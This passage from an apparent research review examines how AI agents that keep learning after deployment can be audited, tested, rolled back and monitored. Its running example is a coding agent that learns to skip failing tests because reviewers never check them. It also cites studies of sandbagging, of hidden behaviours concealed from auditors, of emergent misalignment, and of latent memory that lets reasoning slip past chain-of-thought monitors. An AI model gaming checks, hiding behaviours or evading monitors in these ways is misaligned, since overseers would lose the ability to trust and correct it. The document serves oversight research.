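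Here |B| is the number of background batches of ordinary text (1,000), and n_i is the number that use slot i. A slot that every background batch uses scores zero, so training does not change it. Without this selection, training the memory layer still caused catastrophic forgetting.

The result comes from a small model built with a memory layer from the start, although *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models that have already been trained. The baselines also used a different optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates), but Lin and colleagues report that sparse finetuning forgot less even when every method used the same one.

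An inspector could read all 1,000 trivia facts and confirm that each is true without finding any sign that training on them would make the model lose most of its ability to answer other questions. Sparse updates would also be easier to trace, since the software could log which slots each batch changed. But each slot contains 1,024 numbers, so a single step can still change 512,000 of them, and different lessons can share slots.

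### Training on the text being read

Test-time training applies the same update rule to the text the model is currently working on. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the software measures how well the model predicted them and takes one gradient step, so a text of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates. The updates change only the feedforward layers (the parts that process each token separately) in the last quarter of the network. Each transformer block in that quarter also has a second, frozen feedforward layer, which protects what the model learned earlier.

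Plain updates of this kind help very little, because ordinary training prepares a model to work well without further changes. Tandon and colleagues instead train the initial weights so that the model predicts well after the updates, which is what "end-to-end" refers to. Training this way requires computing gradients of gradients, and was 3.4 times slower than usual on texts of 8,000 tokens.

With three billion parameters, the model processed a context of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times faster than a transformer with full attention, and it predicted the text slightly better. Some of that advantage existed before the first update, so learning from the text can't account for all of it. The model was very bad at recalling details: it found a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Like LiveMem's matrix, such a memory seems better suited to general patterns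 than to individual events.

Once the model has generated 1,000 tokens, it trains on those too, so its training data includes text that didn't exist before the job began. Tandon and colleagues adapt the model to one text at a time, so their method isn't yet deployment-time learning.

### What a model does with an implanted fact

An inspector who has the training data can try to predict the result from it, whatever the method. Experiments with invented facts suggest that this often works. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B treat 24 false claims as true, one at a time. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They compared three methods: stating the claim persuasively in the system prompt, editing the weights associated with it, and synthetic document finetuning. In synthetic document finetuning,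 a language model writes 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume the claim is true, and training on them produces a LoRA adapter.

Training on documents worked best overall. The trained model used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the claim also affected its estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs. It usually kept to an implanted claim when told that it had been trained on something false, and during four rounds of argument with another model. Prompting also affected the model's work, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) likewise found that models were more likely to abandon facts supplied in the prompt than facts trained in through documents when repeatedly challenged. Telling a coding agent that "reviewers never check skipped tests" is false may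 therefore have less effect if it learned the claim in training than if it read the claim in its notes.

In these cases, reading the documents would have given someone a good idea of what the model learned. The match wasn't perfect. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Models also brought up the implanted claims in unrelated conversations until Slocum and colleagues marked the documents with a tag and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages.

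It is harder to predict how far a new fact or opinion will change behaviour. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal and conservative conversations. Their answers shifted less on questions further from the training topics, but the training still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. Anthropic found that training models on documents about reward hacking changed how often the models hacked their rewards. Most of the change came in the first 64 training steps, which covered about 59 million tokens. A company's agent may come across far less text on any one subject.

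### Broad changes from narrow data

Emergent misalignment is a clear case of a model learning more than its data seems to contain. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia, the trained GPT-4o produced insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model.

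The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that in control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that a user had requested for teaching purposes. What the model learned therefore depended on the reason the request implied for writing bad code. An auditor who only scanned the training data for flawed code would have flagged the teaching examples too.

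Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, and counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse on 240 unfinished sentences. One of these began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with an armed attack after training on insecure code. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both runs, and three more showed it in one.

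Model size doesn't reliably predict whether the effect appears. Betley and colleagues saw it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, as Nature Asia notes, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data. They also cite a study in which training on reward hacks that contained no harmful content had the same effect. That study is the closest to the skipped-test case, though the effect was weak or absent in its two smaller Qwen models.

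In the models that became misaligned, the misalignment became detectable only after they had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping training early. Some of those early versions may still have been somewhat affected, since they counted as "safe" if they showed no statistically significant difference from the secure-code model. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. Early stopping is also hard to apply to a system that keeps learning for months, because its training has no obvious last step.

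Researchers disagree about the cause. One account, which *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) summarises, is that a broad change of persona is an easier solution for the model than a narrow one. On this account, "be the kind of assistant that does harm" explains the insecure code more simply than "write flawed code but otherwise stay the same". *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open, because researchers have tested the competing accounts on different models and data. It also reports that the data affects the kind of misalignment. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations.

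A model can generalise strangely even from harmless data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data* mentions a model whose apparent identity shifted after training on outdated names for birds. It also reports the objection that purely narrow data is unrealistic and that researchers should mix in ordinary examples. A month of varied job logs would probably have a weaker effect than thousands of examples of the same fault. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes three countermeasures that reduced misalignment but made what remained depend on particular prompts, some of them entirely harmless.

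### Traits that the data never mentions

An expert could see that the code used in emergent misalignment was bad, but a reader would notice nothing in the training data for subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model with a system prompt saying that it loves cats continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains something other than numbers. A student model then trains on 10,000 of these lists without seeing the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then says "cat" more often than it did before training.

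This is close to distilling a context into weights, except that the context leaves no visible trace and a person reading the lists sees only numbers. Small statistical differences seem to carry the trait. Nief and colleagues cite a study which found that the effect disappears if training ignores the tokens on which the teacher and student would have made different predictions.

Nief and colleagues also show that subliminal learning is fragile. A preference for cats transferred best with an adapter of rank 8 and one for eagles with rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. Llama 3.1 didn't show subliminal learning. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, so they call it an artifact of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it finetunes them, so nobody outside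 the company can tell whether the same explanation applies. The finding offers only limited reassurance about deployment-time learning, because adapters are a common way to update a model.

Where the effect occurred, it was surprisingly concentrated, though no single number in the adapter contained the preference. At ranks below 64, the strongest direction in each adapter matrix was enough to reproduce most of the effect. The student had trained with a system prompt that began "You are Qwen". Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the preference, while switching it on everywhere except at that word recovered very little.

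Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Training a rank-32 adapter with the default system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, raised this to 50.4%. With the system prompt removed, the rate for the same adapter was 12.9%, so an inspector who tested it only without the prompt would have seen very little of the preference.

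## Reading, testing and undoing weight updates

An inspector who wants to know what a weight update stored can usually compare the model from before the update with the one from after, which researchers call model diffing. The inspector can subtract one model's activations from the other's, train the updated model to describe its own change, or give both models the same tasks. The first two methods have worked well on models that researchers trained to do one particular thing. There is much less evidence that they would work on an agent that has been training on its own jobs for months.

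### Comparing activations

The Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, requires both models but none of the training data. The software runs both models on 10,000 passages of web text that have nothing to do with the training. At each of the first five tokens, it subtracts the original model's activation from the updated model's, using a layer halfway up the network, and averages the results:

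δ_j = average of (h_j of the updated model − h_j of the original model)

Here j is the position of the token. The inspector then has five vectors to turn into words. One way is to insert a vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat the last item in a list, and see which tokens the model produces. Another is to add an enlarged copy of the vector to the updated model's activations while it answers everyday requests. When Minder and colleagues did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

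They tested the method on 33 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Most had learned a false fact from synthetic documents. Others had been trained on bad advice or to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. A GPT-5 agent studied the decoded vectors and described what each model had been trained on. A second model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had the general subject right.

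| What the agent could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% of models | 30% |
| Activation differences alone | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The agent identified the model's love of cats without prompting it, although a person reading the number lists would have found nothing. It was much better at identifying the subject of the training than the details.

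Training on cake recipes shows up even when a model reads random web pages, which Minder and colleagues think is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by leaning towards cakes whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the updated model's activation that lay along δ with the original model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

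Mixing in other data weakens the trace because a constant bias towards cakes raises the loss on the other examples. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 training documents reduced the trace significantly. With 40,000 of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. Mixing also made the false facts harder to learn in a small Llama model, but this effect was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore learn what its trainers intended while leaving little trace for this method to detect.

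A month of a coding agent's job logs probably have the company's code and programming language in common, so the average difference between the two models' activations would point to those. The agent skips a test only when one fails, so activations on random web pages, where no test fails, would probably not reveal this habit. The inspector could run both models on prompts with failing tests and subtract the activations there, but would have to suspect the habit first.

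### Training a model to describe its own update

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, have the updated model describe the change itself. They start from an original model M and make thousands of finetuned versions M_i, each with a change they already know. They then train a single adapter A, attached to each version in turn, to give the right answer y_i to a fixed question q:

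loss = average of −log p(y_i | q), computed with M_i plus A

Afterwards they attach the same adapter to versions it has never encountered and ask the question again.

In the first experiment, each version had a favourite topic that it brought up only if a message began with a particular three-digit code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and held back 100. They asked "What topic were you trained on?" without giving the code. The answers from Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. The score was still 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character placed anywhere in the message, a type of trigger the adapter hadn't been trained on. The adapter was trained only on rank-1 updates but also worked on higher-rank ones. On updates that changed all the weights, it worked well with a Gemma model but less well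 with Qwen3-4B.

In the second experiment, each version trained on 100 news stories about one event, and the adapter had to recover a headline that the stories never stated outright. With Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.22. But the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news versions and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic versions, both little better than using no adapter.

The method also failed to find triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 test versions right in any of five models. They suspect that finding triggers is inherently harder. To describe a behaviour, a model only has to produce something like it, whereas finding the trigger may require running a recognition process backwards, like working out a password from the program that checks it. The coding agent might therefore be able to report that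 it skips tests, but not what triggers this.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader generalisation from the same idea. They used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and built 682 finetuned versions in eight categories. One version introduced errors only when asked to fix spelling, and another always chose the cheapest home. They also added a second training stage that favoured accurate descriptions over plausible but false ones.

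One of their tests used nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. The models' training data was either harmless or encrypted, so someone reading it might not have noticed the attack. Another model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, which included compliance with harmful requests 57.8% of the time, though the adapter never mentioned the cipher.

The adapter seems to draw out information that the model already has. In Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer reached 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on every layer. With an adapter, the share of correct self-descriptions also rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size.

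The most serious fault of these adapters is that they report behaviours the model doesn't have, usually ones from the adapter's own training set. This was worst when Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to the original model, which had none of the implanted behaviours. They also tested two models from the UK AI Security Institute that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The adapter reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about these models and in 15.8% of its answers about comparable models that don't sandbag, so a single report only about doubles the odds that a model sandbags.

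Building an adapter requires training hundreds of models first, but applying it to a new version takes little compute. A company that updates its agent every few hours could question every version this way. Some of the reports about each version would be false, so the company would have to check them with tests of behaviour.

### How much the tools help an auditor

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing methods on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. One behaviour resembles skipping tests. When given an impossible programming problem, the model writes code that outputs the answers the tests expect and presents it as a complete solution. After implanting the behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit to them.

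An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Starting the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
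| Having the model continue plain text outside a chat | 58.0% |
| Introspection adapter | 59% |

For the third, fourth and fifth tools, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without those prompts, the investigator did no better with these tools than with chat alone. The last figure comes from Shenoy and colleagues, who report 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that reads or changes activations. The adapter is only slightly ahead of the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report, so a company might do nearly as well with well-chosen prompts and no access to the model's internals.

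The averages combine very different results for different kinds of training. Having the model continue plain text worked in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, presumably because it then wrote similar documents. Models that had learned from example conversations were harder to audit. For those also given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, no tool in the original comparison beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse than plain chat. An agent that trains on its own job logs also learns from examples, but it probably hasn't been trained against confessing, which would make it easier to audit than the hardest of these models.

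A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the investigator. One tool breaks activations down into recognisable features. In the models that wrote code to satisfy the tests, it found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The honesty tool did harm because it led models to report faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

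### From one implanted behaviour to months of learning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that learned one fact, topic or behaviour from purpose-made data. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that such models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems emerge more diffusely. Minder and colleagues' results support this. Training for a moderately broad field left a weaker readable trace in the activation differences than narrow training did, and ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, left little or none.

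They also compared some finetuned models with the version from before chat training, so the difference included both chat training and finetuning. The agent identified the narrow subject about as well as before. This helps someone looking for that subject, but it also means that training on one uniform batch of logs could hide the traces of everything else a deployed agent had learned.

The closest thing to a mixed update in these studies is a model with dozens of related habits, all serving a hidden aim of exploiting biases in the program that scored its answers. With the adapter attached, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 habits, compared with two without the adapter, but they never disclosed the aim behind them. A coding agent might similarly report that it keeps summaries short and skips unreliable tests without mentioning that reviewers don't check.

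Shenoy and colleagues also found that the adapter worked better when they trained it before the model acquired the behaviour. They tested two behaviours, one of which was writing code to satisfy the tests. The model described these behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when it acquired them after the adapter was trained, and in 8% and 10% when the adapter was built from a model that already had them. A company should therefore build its adapter from the version it released, before the agent has learned anything on the job. Whether that adapter would still work after months of updates is unknown.

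Reinforcement learning presents a further difficulty. *WaXup* (2026) creates extra training examples for such adapters by averaging the weights of existing models. This worked across some changes in training method, but the paper describes extending it to reinforcement learning and broader shifts in behaviour as still challenging. Averaging can't supply behaviours that none of the existing models has. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same kind of adapter to address broader shifts. Cursor updates its coding model by reinforcement learning on the work of many users, so these updates combine both difficulties.

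### Testing a model that keeps changing

An inspector can test an agent's behavior without examining its internals, by giving it failing tests and seeing whether it skips them. If it skips none of 300, the inspector can be about 95% confident that it skips fewer than 1% of such tests, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. This result applies only to the version tested. At Cursor's rate of up to 33 updates a week, checking every version for this one habit would take up to 9,900 runs a week.

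Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue that evaluation before release relies on two assumptions. The system must behave the same way over time, and it must behave the same way for every user. A learning system breaks both. They write its answer to an input x as a draw from

p(· | z, x)

where z is the system's internal state, including its memories and weights. In a frozen system z never changes, so a test at release tells the developer about every later copy. In a learning system each copy has its own history and therefore its own z, and the copy that works for careless reviewers may end up behaving differently from the one that works for careful ones. Filters and monitors become outdated too if the developer has tuned them only on the version it released.

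Since nobody can test every copy after every update, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying the paths a system's behaviour can take. Before release, evaluators would put many copies through long simulated deployments in what they call trajectory elicitation sandboxes. Some copies would receive tasks the evaluators chose, some would work for simulated users who react to the copies' actions, and some would choose their own next steps. At intervals, the evaluators would pause the learning, measure what each copy can do and tends to do, and then resume the learning.

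These measurements would also train a predictive monitor. Each training example would contain the system's state at one point, the interactions that followed, and its measured behaviour afterwards. After release, the monitor would forecast a particular copy's future behaviour, with a calibrated estimate of uncertainty, so that the developer could intervene early.

For the coding agent, some simulated reviewers would have to approve work without looking at skipped tests. A copy that worked for them for a simulated month might well learn to skip tests, and the developer would then find out about the danger before any customer did. But someone would have to think of including such reviewers, and the agent might recognise the simulation and behave differently in it.

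Pacchiardi and colleagues point to two properties of complex systems that could defeat the plan. One is chaotic sensitivity, in which tiny differences between two copies grow exponentially:

d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt)

Here d is the difference between the copies at time t, and λ is positive in a chaotic system. If the difference doubles every week, a difference of 0.1% grows to about 100% in ten weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would then extend a useful forecast by only a little over three weeks. Weather forecasts have the same problem, even though meteorologists know the equations well.

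The other property is that a system may have several attractors, or patterns of behaviour it settles into depending on where it starts. If reviewers happen to approve an agent's first few skipped tests, it skips more, receives more approvals and comes to skip tests habitually. If they reject the first few, it learns to repair tests and seldom tries skipping again. A thousand simulated deployments that all began with a rejection would reveal only the second pattern. Finding only good paths, however many, therefore doesn't prove that there are no bad ones. An attacker could look for the paths that the evaluators missed.

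Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal leaves open whether real learning systems have these properties. To find out, they recommend starting with the memory features that assistants already have. They also suggest designing systems that are easier to forecast, for example by using update rules that make copies more alike over time or by limiting how much a system may learn before someone checks it. Even if long-range forecasts prove impossible, the simulated deployments could still uncover some bad habits in advance.

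### Going back to an earlier version

If the company finds that its agent has learned to skip tests, the surest remedy is to restore a version saved before it learned this. Detaching an adapter also restores the original model, provided nobody has merged the adapter into the weights. Either step recovers the old weights exactly, so the company doesn't need to understand what the update stored.

Saving each version of an adapter takes little storage. An adapter with 13 million numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 26 megabytes, so a week of 33 updates needs less than a gigabyte. A full copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at the same precision takes up 140 gigabytes, and 33 copies would need 4.6 terabytes.

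The company also has to decide how far back to go. Programmers looking for the change that broke a program test a version from the middle of its history, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. For four weeks of updates, or 132 versions, this method would take at most eight rounds of testing. It works if the habit appeared at one point and stayed. If the rate of skipping rose gradually from 1% to 60%, or rose and then fell, the company would have to choose a rate it considers unacceptable and test more versions.

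Restoring the earlier version also undoes any useful fixes the agent has learned since. Ding and colleagues list rollback as a new target for attack. One can imagine someone causing a false alarm so that the company restores a version with a known weakness. The reviewers still approve work without checking for skipped tests, so unless the company changes that, the restored agent will probably learn to skip tests again.

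Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest automatic circuit-breakers that would pause or roll back learning when a monitor can no longer predict how the learning will progress. This would limit how much useful learning the company loses, provided the monitor detects the problem in time.

### Removing a single lesson

Machine unlearning means removing one thing a model has learned while keeping the rest. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates memory inside the model as having the weakest support for auditing and deletion, and external stores such as text as having the strongest. Its internal memory category includes KV caches as well as weights.

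Subtracting the offending update seems like the obvious solution, since the company could have saved it. But suppose the agent trains first on batch A, which contains the bad approvals, and then on batch B. Its weights are then

θ₂ = θ₀ − η∇ℓ_A(θ₀) − η∇ℓ_B(θ₁)

The last term depends on θ₁, the weights after batch A. Subtracting the middle term leaves a step calculated for a model that had already learned from A, so the result differs from a model trained only on B. The difference may be small after one update but could be large after hundreds more.

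The exact way to undo batch A is to return to the version before it and train again on everything except A. Even this may fail if the agent produces its own training data. After batch A the agent skipped more tests, so the logs in batch B contain skipped tests that reviewers approved. The company would have to remove those too. It can't recreate the logs the agent would have produced without the habit, because users would have responded to different work.

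It takes less compute to train the lesson out of the current model, for example by making the bad attempts less probable while keeping the good ones as probable as before. The model may then become less likely to repeat those particular logs but still skip tests in a new repository. Training can also make a model less likely to admit to a behaviour without removing it. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, confessions became far rarer, but every model still showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. With an introspection adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their hidden behaviour at least once.

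The result from Sheshadri and colleagues shows that asking the agent whether it still skips tests is a poor check. It doesn't show how well a serious attempt at removal would work, because they designed that training to conceal the behaviour. To check a removal, the company should give the agent failing tests in repositories and situations that weren't used in the removal, and repeat this after later updates, since the agent is still learning.

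Developers could also suppress the change while the model runs. Minder and colleagues replaced the activations along one direction with the original model's values, which made their models worse at predicting the documents they had been trained on. But they measured only prediction, and only in models with a single implanted subject. A habit learned from months of mixed logs may not lie along one direction.

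### Keeping the training text

Most of these remedies depend on keeping the logs the agent trained on, which also help the company decide what to test. Goel and colleagues note that outsiders often can't get the training data, and that there may be too much of it to work with directly.

The text alone isn't enough for reinforcement learning, because training on the same log can strengthen or weaken a behavior depending on the reward. A useful record would also contain the rewards, the order of the batches, the training software's settings and the model version that produced each log. With these, the company could repeat the training closely and check whether leaving out certain sessions prevents the habit.

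Such a record shows where a lesson came from only if someone can recognise the lesson in the data. It wouldn't have revealed the love of cats in the number lists or the compliance in the encrypted examples. In such cases, someone could still train several copies on different parts of the data and see which copies acquired the trait, without understanding how the data carried it. That takes many training runs, and a habit that is learned only from several parts together might not appear in any copy.

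Keeping everything also conflicts with requests to delete personal data. If a customer asks the company to erase its code, the company has to delete the logs that contain it. The model may still behave in ways it learned from those logs, but the company can no longer look up where that behaviour came from. It would have to retrain the model without the logs before deleting them, or record which updates used them so that it could at least go back to a version from before the first of those updates.

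## What each form of memory does to chain-of-thought monitoring

Chain-of-thought monitoring works partly because a transformer can't reason at length without writing some of it down. Text memory doesn't change this. Latent state can change it a lot, because it may let a model carry intermediate results from one job to the next without putting them into words. A weight update between jobs doesn't change how much a model can reason without writing, but a model that learned a conclusion in training doesn't have to work it out again, so the conclusion may never appear in the text.

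### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases its case for monitoring on how transformers work. Each layer uses results from the layer below, both for the current token and for earlier ones. Information inside the model can therefore move up through the layers or forward to later tokens, but never back down. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the software picks a token and feeds it back in. So any reasoning too long for one forward pass has to go through the chain of thought at some point.

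Suppose a model has 60 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. (Real models don't divide their work so neatly.) A 50-step calculation fits in one forward pass, but a 500-step calculation needs at least nine, and the model has to write something down at least eight times in between.

The model could in theory write these intermediate results in words whose meanings nobody else knows. Korbak and colleagues expect that by default it will use words much as people do, because it learned language from human text. They warn that this could change if developers greatly scale up reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not anyone can follow the steps.

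They also distinguish between a model's need to reason in text and its tendency to do so. A model has to write out some of its reasoning on hard tasks, but it often does so on easier tasks too. For example, models have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating. Monitors benefit from this tendency, but training could remove it, for instance by penalising long chains of thought.

Marking a test as skipped takes one line and almost no reasoning, so a coding agent can do it without thinking in text. The agent needs more reasoning to work out, from approvals scattered over several weeks, that reviewers never check skipped tests, but it only has to do this once. After that it can rely on the stored conclusion, and whether a monitor sees the conclusion depends on where the agent stored it.

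### How well monitors do in tests

Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought, according to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026). Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a transformer can in principle hide reasoning undetectably in ordinary text, and that training a model to do so would probably work eventually.

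Guan and colleagues, also in 2025, published a set of tests in which one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some, the experimenters add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether it influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps behind a correct answer, or say whether the output has a certain property, such as containing code that games the reward.

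The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none of the negative ones.

OpenAI runs these tests on its own models, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. The monitors that could read the chain of thought also generally did better when it was longer.

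*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that takes fewer resources. A language model grades the chain of thought for legibility, meaning only that it reads as coherent language, and for coverage, meaning that it includes the reasoning one would expect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a sanity check that can't certify a chain of thought as interpretable. For example, a coding agent could explain clearly and completely why a test is unreliable but leave out that it expects nobody to look.

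### The longest computation without a readable step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify the argument about layers. They represent a model's computation as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, so operations that can run in parallel add no extra depth. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because the additions can be done in three rounds that leave four sums, then two, then one. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

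Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two readable points, such as two tokens. The table gives upper bounds on this depth for several designs. L is the number of layers, D the length of the model's vectors, T the number of tokens and K the number of latent reasoning steps. O means the bound leaves out constant factors.

| Design | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | What limits the path |
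|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | O(L(log T + log D)) | Every new token is readable |
| Network with recurrent blocks | O((L + T) log D) | State passes from token to token, so the path grows with the text |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors | O(K · L(log T + log D)) | The path runs through every latent step |
| Model with lasting opaque memory | None in terms of L, T and D | The memory may contain results from any number of earlier runs |

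For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a bound of

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

Ten of the model's 62 layers attend to the whole context, and each sums over all T tokens twice, so the bound includes 20 × log₂ T. The other layers attend only to a fixed-size window. With 131,072 tokens, log₂ T is 17, so the bound is 11,322 + 20 × 17 = 11,662. Doubling the context would add only 20.

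The last row of the table matters most for deployment-time learning. A model can read an opaque memory, process it further and write the result back, and it can repeat this each time the company runs it. Counting the writes could give an upper bound on the depth, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that bound to be too high to reassure anyone.

### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

The calculation depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that partly to judgement. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets conditions that someone can check before training starts. The model must first have learned to imitate material people understand, which can include code and images. It may output only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few special markers with known meanings.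 Later changes may not make the model treat the tokens as another kind of data, and training may not send gradients back through those tokens. Points that meet these conditions are "natural-language-rooted", and the longest path between them is the NLS depth (for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth).

The two groups disagree about some designs. When a model passes on a mixture of likely tokens instead of a single token, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the mixture interpretable, because the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues count it as opaque, because the model's original training didn't include such mixtures. Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that tools for reading vectors can fully replace a readable chain of thought, so they assign a high depth to DiffusionGemma, even though Engels and colleagues could mostly read its vectors.

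For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a context of S tokens, the NLS depth is roughly

L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 5,160.

This is less than half the figure for Gemma 3 27B, a model of similar size, because Sheffield and colleagues allow each operation in the circuit to do more. For the smaller Gemma 3 1B, they get 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490. Depths are therefore comparable only if they were calculated using the same method.

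### What memory adds to the depth

Text memory adds no depth under either definition, because the path ends at every note the agent writes, every text summary that replaces a long context, and every written message to another agent. The 60-layer model would still have a depth of 5,160 after keeping notes for a year.

Suppose the agent stores vectors instead. Once a day it reads yesterday's vectors, runs them through one forward pass and saves the result. After a year, the longest opaque path runs through 365 forward passes, which gives a depth of 365 × 5,160, or about 1.9 million. The amount of text the agent writes doesn't change this depth, because the path through the vectors bypasses the text.

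Ordinary growth in model size would take decades to have a similar effect. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, and they assume this number grows with the square root of training compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold every year, depth will grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, per year and take 29 years to increase by a factor of 365. None of the open models that reason in text has a depth above 17,000.

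The increase depends on how the stored vectors re-enter the model. If the software saves a KV cache and loads every vector back into the layer it came from, information still moves only up through the layers or forward to later tokens, as if the old tokens were still in the context. The depth then grows very slowly with the length of the history. The long chain in the example comes from feeding results from the model's upper layers back into its lower ones.

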